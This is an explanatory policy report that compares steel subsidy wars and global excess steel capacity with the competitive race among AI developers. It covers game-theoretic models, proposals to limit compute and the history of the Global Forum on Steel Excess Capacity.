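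A country that keeps the agreement gets 16 every period. A cheat gets 18 for *L* periods and 11.52 in every period after that. Compared with keeping the agreement, it gains 2 per period at first and later loses 4.48 per period. How these compare depends on the discount factor *δ*, which is the value today of one unit of income a period from now. Adding up the two streams, restraint pays if:

4.48*δ*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 2(1 − *δ*<sup>*L*</sup>), or *δ*<sup>*L*</sup> ≥ 2/6.48 ≈ 0.309

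A discount factor of 0.31 is enough to sustain the agreement if the other side detects a violation after one period, but it has to be about 0.75 if detection takes four periods. Information sharing can help by speeding up detection, which makes the agreement attractive even to less patient governments.

South's threat to retaliate is believable because retaliating is better for it than doing nothing. If North keeps paying a subsidy of 3, South gets 9 without a subsidy of its own and about 10.1 with its best reply.

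South's firm has to know about the subsidy from the start, or it wouldn't cut its output. But South's government may need years to detect the subsidy, that is, to establish that the firm is losing sales to a subsidy rather than to a more efficient competitor. Published figures on subsidies and capacity would shorten that delay.

If each period lasts one year, a patient government can easily meet these conditions. A government that discounts the future at 5% a year would keep the agreement even if cheating took 22 years to detect. A minister who expects to lose office soon, and values next year's income at half of this year's, would keep it only if detection took no more than a year. Slow detection is therefore unlikely to fully explain why governments have failed to limit subsidies. Short political horizons or a desire for domestic production may matter more.

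*Profit-Shifting Export Subsidies and the Sustainability of Free Trade* (Collie, 1993) finds that free trade can last in a repeated game of this kind if governments are patient enough and the countries are similar enough. Similarity matters because a country with a very competitive firm may be better off in a trade war than under free trade.

### When a lead is permanent

Cheating can itself make the countries different. Suppose that while North is cheating, its firm learns to make each unit for 1 less, and South's firm can never catch up. South then discovers North's subsidy and retaliates with its own. In the subsidy war that follows, North pays its firm 3 per unit and South pays 2. North's firm makes 6 units at a margin of 3, so North gets 18 per period, while South gets 8.

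North now gets at least 18 in every period by breaking the agreement, both before and after South finds out, compared with 16 for keeping it. South's retaliation therefore no longer deters North at any discount factor.

Information would help South only if it came early enough to stop North from gaining the lead. An agreement would then need either inspectors who can spot cheating before the cheater benefits, along with some means of stopping it, or a penalty from outside the industry. Whether a lead in AI would last in this way is disputed, and the answer strongly affects the results of AI race models.

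### Why surplus plants stay open

Closing a plant doesn't recover what it cost to build, so the plant is worth running as long as its revenue covers its running costs. *Barriers to exit in the steel sector* (Rimini, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2020) explains why this keeps steel mills open for so long. The equipment lasts for decades and has little use outside steelmaking. It can even have negative value, because the owner has to pay to dismantle it and clean up the site. Demand for steel also rises and falls, so an owner who closes in a slump may miss the next boom. The paper estimates that a steel plant has only about a one in four chance of closing within 40 years.

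Workers and local governments also resist plant closures. A large plant can employ thousands of people and support many more jobs nearby, according to the OECD's *A level playing field is needed for a brighter outlook*. Rimini and colleagues describe a survey of 3,000 workers who lost their jobs at Bethlehem Steel's Lackawanna plant in New York State in the early 1980s. Three years later, 38% had found new work, 34% were still looking and 27% had retired early. If a local government lets its plant close, the job losses fall on its own area, while plants elsewhere, including abroad, benefit from higher steel prices.

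Each owner would also prefer a competitor to close first. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *Exit* (1985) studies this problem in a shrinking market where each firm must either run its whole plant or close it. It finds that the largest firm leaves first if all firms have the same cost per unit.

*Small is Successful!?* (Erlei and Springmann, 2006) describes a market with two firms, one with 10 units of capacity and the other with 17. Each unit of capacity costs 6 per period, and the price for any given output falls by 10% per period. From period 4, the two firms together lose money. Alone in the market, the large firm could make a profit until period 6 and the small one until period 10. The small firm would lose about 30 if it had to share the market in periods 4 to 6, but would then earn about 52 on its own. The large firm knows that the small one therefore gains by waiting, so it leaves in period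 4. When students played the game for money, the large firm left in exactly that period 78% of the time.

Real industries fit this prediction less well. In *Exit from Declining Industries*, Lieberman (1990) studied 30 chemical products and found that small plants closed more often, but that among plants of the same size, those owned by large companies with several plants were more likely to close. Rimini and colleagues estimated that the smallest steel plants had a 48% chance of closing within 30 years, compared with 1% for the largest. Large plants often have lower unit costs, which can reverse the prediction, and governments may also be more willing to rescue a major employer.

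In Ghemawat and Nalebuff's model, firms know each other's costs, so the firm that would be outlasted leaves without holding out. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), each firm knows only its own costs. It may stay on at a loss in the hope that its rival is weaker, but grows less hopeful the longer the rival stays. In *Estimating a War of Attrition*, Takahashi (2015) estimated that such waiting delayed the closure of American cinemas in the 1950s by an average of 2.7 years.

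Access to credit can determine which firm outlasts its rival. In a second version of their experiment, Erlei and Springmann limited each firm's losses, with a much tighter limit for the small firm. The small firm had almost always outlasted its rival in the first version, but now it gave up in period 4 or 5 in 59% of cases. A government that offers its own firm soft loans, which have easier terms than a bank would give, removes such a limit. Rimini and colleagues consider these loans especially harmful when the lender keeps replacing old ones with new ones, so that the firm never repays. Loan guarantees have a similar effect, because suppliers and banks keep dealing with a firm they would otherwise expect to fail.

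If only one government lends in this way, its firm can outlast a more efficient competitor. If the rival government does the same, neither firm has to leave the market. In 2024, the median subsidy rate of Chinese steel firms was 15 times that of firms in OECD countries, according to the OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying*.

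## Would building less compute slow the AI race?

Building less compute would probably slow AI progress, though not in proportion, and it wouldn't by itself make developers more careful. Racing dynamics are the pressure on rivals to go faster and take more risk because each fears that the other will get ahead. Governments in a subsidy war mostly waste money, but AI developers competing for a lead can also neglect safety, and the damage may fall on people outside the race.

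### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

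A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. It doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can draw level by choosing *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as:

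*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *Δ*, or *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader can only be as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. The table uses the paper's formulas with *µ* = 2, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping all precautions.

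| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge generally make a disaster more likely here. But if *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

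The result on knowledge complicates the case for developers being open with each other. In the subsidy game, sharing information helped by exposing cheats sooner. In the race model, it shows the leader how close its rivals are. OpenAI's chief scientist faced this trade-off when he published the company's record of training progress in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that the record gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. The race model doesn't include agreements, so it can't be used to judge whether he is right. Its result does suggest that an inspector should report whether a developer has kept to a limit, but not how good its models are.

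### What cheap compute would change

The model doesn't include compute. Its teams neglect safety because they dislike losing and are close together in the race, and they would do so however many chips they had. Developers also order data centres partly because they are already racing, so the buildout is at least as much a result of racing as a cause of it.

Cheap compute could still make the race more dangerous by letting more teams enter. When SpaceX cut the rent on its chips by 29% in late 2026, a training run of a given size on those chips became 29% cheaper for a newcomer. A surplus might also narrow the gaps between developers, because having more chips is less of an advantage when anyone can rent them. If the leader's advantage fell from 0.6 to 0.3 at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. But a newcomer matters only if it gets close to the leaders, and a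 start-up that rents a thousand surplus chips doesn't threaten a company with several hundred thousand.

The effect of a limit would depend on whose compute it cut. If it reduced every team's capability by the same amount, the gaps between teams would stay the same, and so would each team's level of safety. If it froze every team's compute at its current level, the leader would keep its advantage and newcomers would stay out. That is safer in the model, but it also protects the leader from competition. A limit that mainly cut the leader's compute would bring its rivals closer and increase the danger.

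The model does not include time, so none of this captures the main reason to slow the race, which is to gain time for safety research. A uniform limit could be worthwhile even if it left developers just as reckless as before, provided they knew more about controlling AI by the time they finished.

### Pricing developers out of the race

MacCarthy, who expects today's shortage of compute to end in a glut, also argues that a slower buildout would calm competition between AI developers. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) start from the local backlash against data centres in the United States, where voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that if the supply of compute grows more slowly, each further training run will cost more, so a developer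 will have less reason to fear that a rival's next model will take its customers. It can then spend less on training and more on serving existing customers.

In a simple example, two developers each decide whether to spend $6 billion training one more model. If only one does, it takes $10 billion of business from the other. If both do, neither gains any customers. Each developer is better off training whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't train, training gains it $4 billion instead of nothing. If the rival does, it loses $6 billion by training instead of $10 billion by not training. Both therefore train, and both lose $6 billion. If scarce compute doubled the cost to $12 billion, each would be better off not training whatever its rival did, so neither would train.

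The argument works only if the cost rises above what developers think they can win. MacCarthy and Klaus think they can win little, because existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest model, has levelled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. But they also think OpenAI and Anthropic are hoping for a permanent and decisive advantage. A developer that values such an advantage at $100 billion will pay $12 billion as readily as $6 billion, provided its investors will lend it the money. Higher prices would then mostly stop smaller developers, while the two leaders would continue.

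Scarcity could also increase enmity. Chinese fears of being cut off from chips have already strengthened the case for a separate Chinese supply, and a government facing a chip shortage may try harder to deny chips to others. In the table, doubling enmity among five teams raises the chance of disaster from 45% to 67% when everyone knows everything. A shortage caused by an agreement might create less resentment than one caused by a rival's export controls.

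### How much progress comes from compute?

Developers can make progress without new data centres by finding better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, quotes three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. The estimates range from halving about every eight months to halving every six, which is a reduction by a factor of roughly three to four each year.

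*当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, estimates how AI compute would grow if companies in the United States finished every data centre under construction, started no others, and could still buy chips. American capacity would level off at 120 to 150 gigawatts around 2028, about 2 to 2.5 times what it is now. "Effective compute", which combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the methods, would still grow about sixfold a year, because chips would do twice as much per watt each year and methods would improve threefold. With unrestricted building, it would grow 12- to 15-fold a year.

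On these figures, two-thirds to three-quarters of the growth, counted in doublings, would continue without any new buildings. An agreement that also stopped companies from buying newer chips would remove another factor of two. A freeze on building would also be slow to take effect, because the data centres already under construction would be enough to train 2027's frontier models.

The calculation wrongly treats methods as independent of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique raises efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Researchers who never got the larger run would hardly benefit from the technique.

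Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the contribution of methods directly. They trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public training datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they improved efficiency about 44 times over six years, or nearly 1.9 times a year. This is well below the usual estimates of three to four times a year. One possible reason is that these models were too small to show the benefits Davidson describes. Patel and Han think better model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable.

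Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a developer with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds for cuts, halving a developer's research compute would slow its research by about 30%. Limits on compute would therefore slow the discovery of methods too, but again by a smaller percentage than the cut.

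### The jump at OpenAI

The most striking data of 2026 don't separate the effect of compute from that of methods either. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text (here, OpenAI's own code) after the first and largest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Their logarithmic measure of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

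Such a sharp change seems to come from better methods, because no company's stock of chips suddenly started growing seven times as fast. LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research at once and began using chips it had been unable to exploit. If so, compute and methods both contributed to the jump, and the new rate may not last.

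Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in capabilities and a trend two to three times as steep. They use a new method, but it still requires a lot of compute. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Lorica reports is one of Anthropic's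 concerns about such limits.

AI companies probably have better evidence. METR's researchers saw some of it when they examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers found most informative, according to their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster.

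### Moving and stockpiling chips

A developer that can't get more chips can move the ones it has from inference to training. GeekPark expects inference to take two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. Moving all of it to training would triple companies' training compute without any new building. But they would lose their revenue, so a company under pressure from its investors would move only part of it. MacCarthy and Klaus expect scarce chips to move the other way, from training to serving customers. The direction depends on how much the developers think they can win.

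The division of compute may matter as much for safety as the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that splits its compute between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. Still, a limit that reduced total compute could leave less for safety research unless it also specified which uses to cut.

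Limiting how developers use chips, but not how many are built, also lets them stockpile compute that they could use all at once if the limits ended. Suppose an agreement restricts the size of training runs but lets companies keep increasing their compute by about 180% a year. After three years they would own 22 times as much as when it began. If the agreement then collapsed, they could put all of it into training within weeks, and safety researchers would face a sudden jump instead of three years of gradual change. A limit on building would prevent this stockpile, although unused improvements in methods would still accumulate. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's progress in 2026 was a small, unplanned example of such a jump.

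### What Anthropic's delay achieves

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

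The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

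The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic paused only pretraining. Its researchers kept working on better methods, with help from its existing models, and they can apply what they learned once pretraining begins in January. The group's model also assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year regardless of progress (ronbodkin, 2026, *AI Takeoff*), so the delay doesn't leave Anthropic with fewer chips.

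The model is sensitive to its other assumptions. In ronbodkin's own version, AI is slower to learn hard-to-measure kinds of research judgement, which moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts at nearly all tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. Since that change alone shifts the date by 20 months, the figure of two to three days is best read as "very little".

A shorter delay can achieve more if developers repeat it. Anthropic is also trying out a rule requiring it to wait 14 days before using each new AI model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate that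 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A limit on everyone's compute would reduce a resource that all this research needs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also from the AI Futures Project, propose that developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research. In their illustration, a typical developer spends 64%, so the cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Developers would keep all their chips and use more of them to serve customers. The cap would therefore slow research much sooner than a halt to construction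 would, but developers could also reverse it much sooner.

The other difference is that rivals would continue at full speed. If Anthropic were six weeks ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay to Anthropic alone would erase its lead. In the race model, losing that lead would leave Anthropic less room to be careful. Anton Leicht similarly argues in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to slow down.

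A limit on all American developers would remove that problem within the United States. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation, before any international agreement, may be good. Parrack thinks the United States could accept such a limit because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But Lifland expects that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably take an agreement with China.

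## What did governments try in steel, and why did capacity keep growing?

Governments have negotiated over surplus steel since 1978 but have never agreed on how much any of them may build. Two attempts to ban steel subsidies collapsed over exceptions, and the promises that followed were voluntary. The most ambitious came from the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity, which brought China and its main competitors together in 2016. China left three years later. The surplus shrank for a while, mostly because China closed mills under its own plan, but is now close to its 2016 record again.

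### Three attempts before the Global Forum

The OECD set up its Steel Committee in October 1978, when the long post-war boom in steel demand had ended and mills in Europe, Japan and the United States were partly idle. Member governments agreed that help for steel companies should be temporary, lead to restructuring and not push the cost of adjustment onto other countries. They could still subsidise a failing mill if they called the money restructuring aid, and the Committee could only discuss such aid. Western Europe made its large capacity cuts in the 1980s under its own compulsory quotas.

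In 1989 President George H. W. Bush extended American quotas on steel imports until March 1992 and promised to use the time to negotiate an end to unfair trade in steel. Negotiators drafted a Multilateral Steel Agreement that would have abolished tariffs and quotas on steel and banned most subsidies, but they couldn't agree on which subsidies should stay legal. The European Community wanted to keep aid for research, environmental protection and plant closures, and developing countries wanted looser rules for their young industries. Exporters also wanted the United States to use fewer trade remedies in return, which American steelmakers opposed. The talks broke down as the quotas expired, and within three months American companies had filed more than 80 petitions for duties on imported steel.

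President George W. Bush tried again in 2001, after a wave of bankruptcies among American steelmakers. About 40 governments met at the OECD, first to compare forecasts of plant closures and then, from late 2002, to draft a ban on steel subsidies. The United States wanted few exceptions. The European Union again wanted them for research, the environment and closures, and developing countries again wanted special treatment. The governments suspended the talks in 2004 and tried but failed to reach a narrower agreement the following year. By then Chinese demand had pushed steel prices so high that few governments saw any urgency.

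The exceptions to a subsidy ban were hard to settle because aid for one purpose frees a company's money for another. If a government pays for a mill's new filters, the mill can spend its own money on a new furnace. A ban that allowed environmental aid would therefore have been easy to get around, but a ban without exceptions would have stopped governments from paying for things they had good reason to want, including the closure of surplus mills.

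### The call from Hangzhou

China's steel industry kept expanding after the 2008 financial crisis. When Chinese demand weakened in the mid-2010s, cheap exports flooded other markets. In September 2016, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Hangzhou, China, and called for a forum on the problem. Fifteen trade ministers quoted the G20 declaration in the *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR).

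The declaration was a compromise. It described the surplus as "a global issue which requires collective responses" and attributed it partly to weak demand. This suited the Chinese hosts, because it implied that the problem wasn't only China's and that some of the surplus might disappear when demand recovered. In return, China accepted a sentence recognising that subsidies can contribute to the surplus. The leaders promised to cooperate and to take "effective steps", but didn't specify how much capacity to cut or by when.

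The Global Forum began work on 16 December 2016 with 33 members, including China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union. Together they accounted for more than 90% of the world's steel production and capacity. The OECD provided the staff and the analysis.

### What members told one another

Members of the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity spent most of its first year exchanging information in three rounds. Each member reported its steelmaking capacity, in most cases plant by plant, and its policies towards the industry. The Forum (2017) published the results, including these capacity figures, in Berlin at the end of the year.

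| Member | Capacity in 2014 (million tonnes) | Capacity in 2016 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,128.5 | 1,073.3 | −4.9% |
| European Union | 235.4 | 223.6 | −5.0% |
| Japan | 132.6 | 129.9 | −2.0% |
| India | 109.9 | 126.3 | +15.0% |
| United States | 114.0 | 113.2 | −0.6% |
| Brazil | 47.4 | 51.5 | +8.5% |
| Mexico | 26.6 | 29.5 | +11.1% |
| All members | 2,075.1 | 2,031.4 | −2.1% |

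Some members cut steel capacity by a total of 71 million tonnes, but others added 27 million, offsetting more than a third of the cuts. Part of this growth was deliberate policy. India told the other members that it expected its capacity to reach 300 million tonnes by 2030–31, more than double the 2016 level, to meet domestic demand. Indonesia also planned to expand.

Members disclosed much less about financial support. The questionnaire covered cheap loans, guarantees and debt forgiveness from state-owned banks, but no member provided any information on them. Only a few admitted to policies meant to keep domestic production going. The capacity data had smaller gaps. South Africa said its law prevented it from sharing plant-level figures, so other members withheld theirs from it, and China's totals left out companies with revenue below 20 million yuan (about $3 million).

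### The promises of Berlin and Paris

In Berlin, members also agreed on six principles. The central one is that governments "should refrain" from subsidies that distort the market, including those that keep uneconomic plants open or pay for plants that nobody would otherwise build. The Berlin report lists examples of such support, including loans on easy terms, tax reductions, cheap land and energy, debt forgiveness, and lax enforcement of bankruptcy law.

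This list is longer than anything the earlier negotiators had considered, and it goes beyond WTO rules. Governments could agree to it without fighting over exceptions because the recommendations were, in the report's words, "made in the G20 spirit of voluntary commitments". According to SteelOrbis, the European steel industry's association welcomed the agreement as a significant step but noted that it was not legally binding. The European Commission's announcement, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Steel* (2017), made the agreement sound stricter by using "must" for what the Berlin report said members should do.

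Members also disagreed about the remedy. China had set a target for closing capacity and was meeting it. American officials thought targets didn't address the cause, because subsidies would lead firms to rebuild whatever a government closed. USTR complained that the report wrongly presented targets as an effective response and lacked complete information on distorting policies in some economies. Steel Market Update (2017) reported that Jamieson Greer, then USTR's chief of staff, said the Forum had made no "meaningful progress" on root causes. The text allowed both sides to continue as before. Members "may" publish goals for cutting capacity, "if appropriate", and governments could expand capacity as long as they didn't use distorting subsidies.

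The Berlin report asked members to tell one another in the first half of 2018 which subsidies they had removed. Ministers met in Paris that September and renewed their commitment to remove them. The European Commission said, as carried by EU Reporter, that exchanging data had helped members agree on concrete steps towards a larger role for the market. But the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2018) stated that promises to provide timely information "have gone unfulfilled" and that the economies most responsible for the surplus had made no concrete progress towards market-based reform. It questioned whether the Forum could achieve its aims.

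By then the United States had stopped waiting for it. In March 2018 it put a 25% tariff on imported steel. Most of the Forum's other members were exempt at first, but from June the tariff also applied to the European Union, Canada and Mexico.

### China's own closures

China announced its plan to cut steel capacity in February 2016, seven months before the Hangzhou summit. The plan aimed to close 100 to 150 million tonnes within five years and to find other work for 500,000 people. By China's own figures, capacity fell by 53.6 million tonnes during 2016. The Forum existed for only the last two weeks of that year, so it cannot have caused the fall.

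The Forum's influence on the closures of 2017 and 2018 is harder to judge. Chinese officials said they had reached the top of the target range, 150 million tonnes, by the end of 2018, two years early. They also shut down about 140 million tonnes of illegal induction furnaces, which melt scrap into poor-quality steel and were mostly missing from official statistics. Regular reviews by 32 other members may have made it awkward for Beijing to abandon its plan halfway, but Beijing had chosen the size of the cut and begun making it before the Forum could review it. Foreign complaints about Chinese exports had started well before the Forum existed and may have contributed to the plan. Beijing also had strong domestic reasons to act, because its mills were losing money and polluting its cities.

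The closures also left the industry's incentives largely unchanged. According to the Berlin report, private companies carried out the overwhelming majority of closures across the Forum's members, although state-owned firms held about a quarter of the capacity whose owner was known. The report warned that local officials might resist central government targets, and that closing plants because they were small could encourage companies to replace them with larger ones.

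China now requires companies to retire old capacity when they build new plants. Sheryl Groeneweg, chair of the OECD Steel Committee, reports in *Steel market pressures mount as global capacity reaches new high* (2026) that these swaps are not producing the expected net reductions, because companies add low-emission furnaces without retiring an equal amount of old capacity.

### China leaves

The Forum's original mandate ran for three years. When ministers met in Tokyo in October 2019, 31 of the 33 members wanted to continue, but China and Saudi Arabia decided to leave. China said that the Forum had done what the G20 had asked of it and that China had already cut more capacity than anyone else. India stepped back in 2020.

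Leaving had no formal cost. No member had promised China anything in return for staying, and the Forum had no penalties.

The remaining members of the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity kept meeting, but the forum gradually changed from a group of producers discussing their own capacity into a coalition of importers discussing other countries' capacity. In their *Ministerial Statement* of October 2020, the members could only recommend that G20 leaders "consider" keeping the subject on their agenda. Russia signed that statement but did not take part in the 2025 ministerial meeting. The statement from the 2025 meeting implies that the members together made about 473 million tonnes of steel a year, roughly a quarter of world output. When the forum began, its members made over 90%. They now include 28 economies that buy almost 70% of the world's steel imports, according to the OECD.

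### Gqeberha and Milwaukee

Ministers from the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity (GFSEC) met in Gqeberha, South Africa, in October 2025. Their statement blamed "non-market policies and practices in non-GFSEC economies" for fuelling the surplus (GFSEC, 2025). They instructed officials to start work on a framework for joint action and agree on its main elements by June 2026. The Australian government, which chaired the meeting, saw this as a step towards a possible agreement among a limited group of countries (DFAT, *Australia chairs the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity*, 2025).

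The Forum adopted the resulting Milwaukee Framework on 30 September 2026. Greer, who had criticised the Berlin report nine years earlier, chaired the meeting as US Trade Representative. According to IANS's *US-led steel forum targets global overcapacity* (2026), members committed to work through their national legal systems to reduce and eliminate distorting subsidies. They also agreed to record where steel was first melted, to cooperate against evasion of duties, and to use trade remedies and other trade measures against steel from countries with a surplus. IANS mentions no capacity limits, deadlines or penalties.

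The earlier texts use firmer verbs for information than for subsidies or capacity:

| Text | Subject | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou declaration, 2016 | Cooperation | "commit to enhance communication and cooperation" |
| Berlin report, 2017 | Subsidies | "should refrain" |
| Berlin report, 2017 | Capacity data | "agree to share updated information" |
| Gqeberha statement, 2025 | Action against the surplus | "should take immediate actions, where possible" |
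| Gqeberha statement, 2025 | Other countries' policies | "will collect and share information" |

Treaties normally use "shall" for an obligation, and none of these phrases uses it. Even "agree" and "will" express political promises that no court or panel can enforce. The Milwaukee commitment on subsidies may be somewhat stronger, but each government would still carry it out under its own laws, and the country with the largest surplus has not joined. Members will probably find the part about trade measures easiest to keep, because most already have the laws and were using them. Kevin Dempsey, who heads the American steel industry's association, welcomed the framework but said it was critical that members follow through.

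### The surplus since 2016

The Forum's first estimate of the world surplus, for 2016, was 737 million tonnes. The surplus had fallen below 600 million by 2019, but the pandemic drove it back up to at least 606 million in 2020. It was 601 million in 2024 and 640 million in 2025. The OECD expected it to reach 745 million by 2028, with capacity growing by up to 139 million tonnes in three years and demand by only 34 million.

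Capacity is already growing faster than that. After the Steel Committee's 100th session in November 2026, Silva (2026) reported in *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* that capacity had reached 2,533 million tonnes in the first half of the year, an annual increase of 88 million and the largest since 2013. Demand was 1.6% lower than a year before. The Committee thinks the surplus could exceed 700 million tonnes by the end of 2026. If demand falls by 1.6% over the whole year, subtracting demand from capacity gives a surplus of about 757 million tonnes, more than the OECD had expected for 2028.

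Forecasts of excess steel capacity have been both too high and too low. In November 2025 the OECD expected a surplus of more than 680 million tonnes for that year, according to SteelOrbis' *OECD warns global steel overcapacity could surpass 680 million mt in 2025* (2025). That forecast was 40 million too high. Steel Times International reported an earlier projection of 630 million for 2026, but the surplus had already passed that level in 2025.

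Much of the surplus ends up abroad. China exported a record 131 million tonnes in 2025, two and a half times as much as in 2020 and more than the European Union produced. Its share of world steel exports rose from 19% in 2019 to about 40% in the first half of 2026.

### Why capacity kept growing

Chinese subsidies have increased since China left the Forum. The typical Chinese steel firm's subsidy rate has nearly doubled since 2019, rising from 10 to 15 times the rate elsewhere. The rate counts grants, tax concessions and cheap loans as a share of the firm's assets.

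Provinces and cities provide much of this support. The OECD counted 59 new provincial and municipal programmes in 2025. Some pay mills by how much they produce or sell, so it is worth keeping a plant open that would otherwise lose money. Others lend to existing producers without requiring closures, and several provinces link support to exports. A national plan to cut capacity has to overcome all of these programmes, much as Beijing's effort to restrain data centre construction has to overcome county governments that want to build.

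Countries other than China are also adding mills. More than 90% of net capacity growth in early 2026 took place outside the OECD, according to *EUROMETAL attended the OECD Steel Committee’s 100th session in Paris* (Silva, 2026). India is building for its own growing market, but its capacity has grown faster than its demand. Governments in the Middle East and North Africa supply their mills with cheap gas and electricity, and Groeneweg singles out Iran as a significant source of new capacity.

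Chinese steelmakers are also building 70 million tonnes of capacity abroad, mainly in South-East Asia and Africa. This is partly leakage, the movement of a restrained activity to places without the restraints. A company that can't easily add a furnace in China, or can't sell Chinese steel in America, can build a mill in a third country and sell from there. Some of the investment instead meets growing demand in South-East Asia. About 86% of the Chinese projects abroad are large blast-furnace plants, which can keep running for decades.

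### Why governments turned to trade remedies

A government needs another country's consent to limit that country's capacity, but it can impose trade remedies such as duties on its own. Duties also protect its own mills and their workers, who vote, whereas a limit on subsidies would take support away from them. Duties can also be imposed fairly quickly. In 2025, the first provisional duties came an average of 144 days after the start of a steel investigation, down from 200 days.

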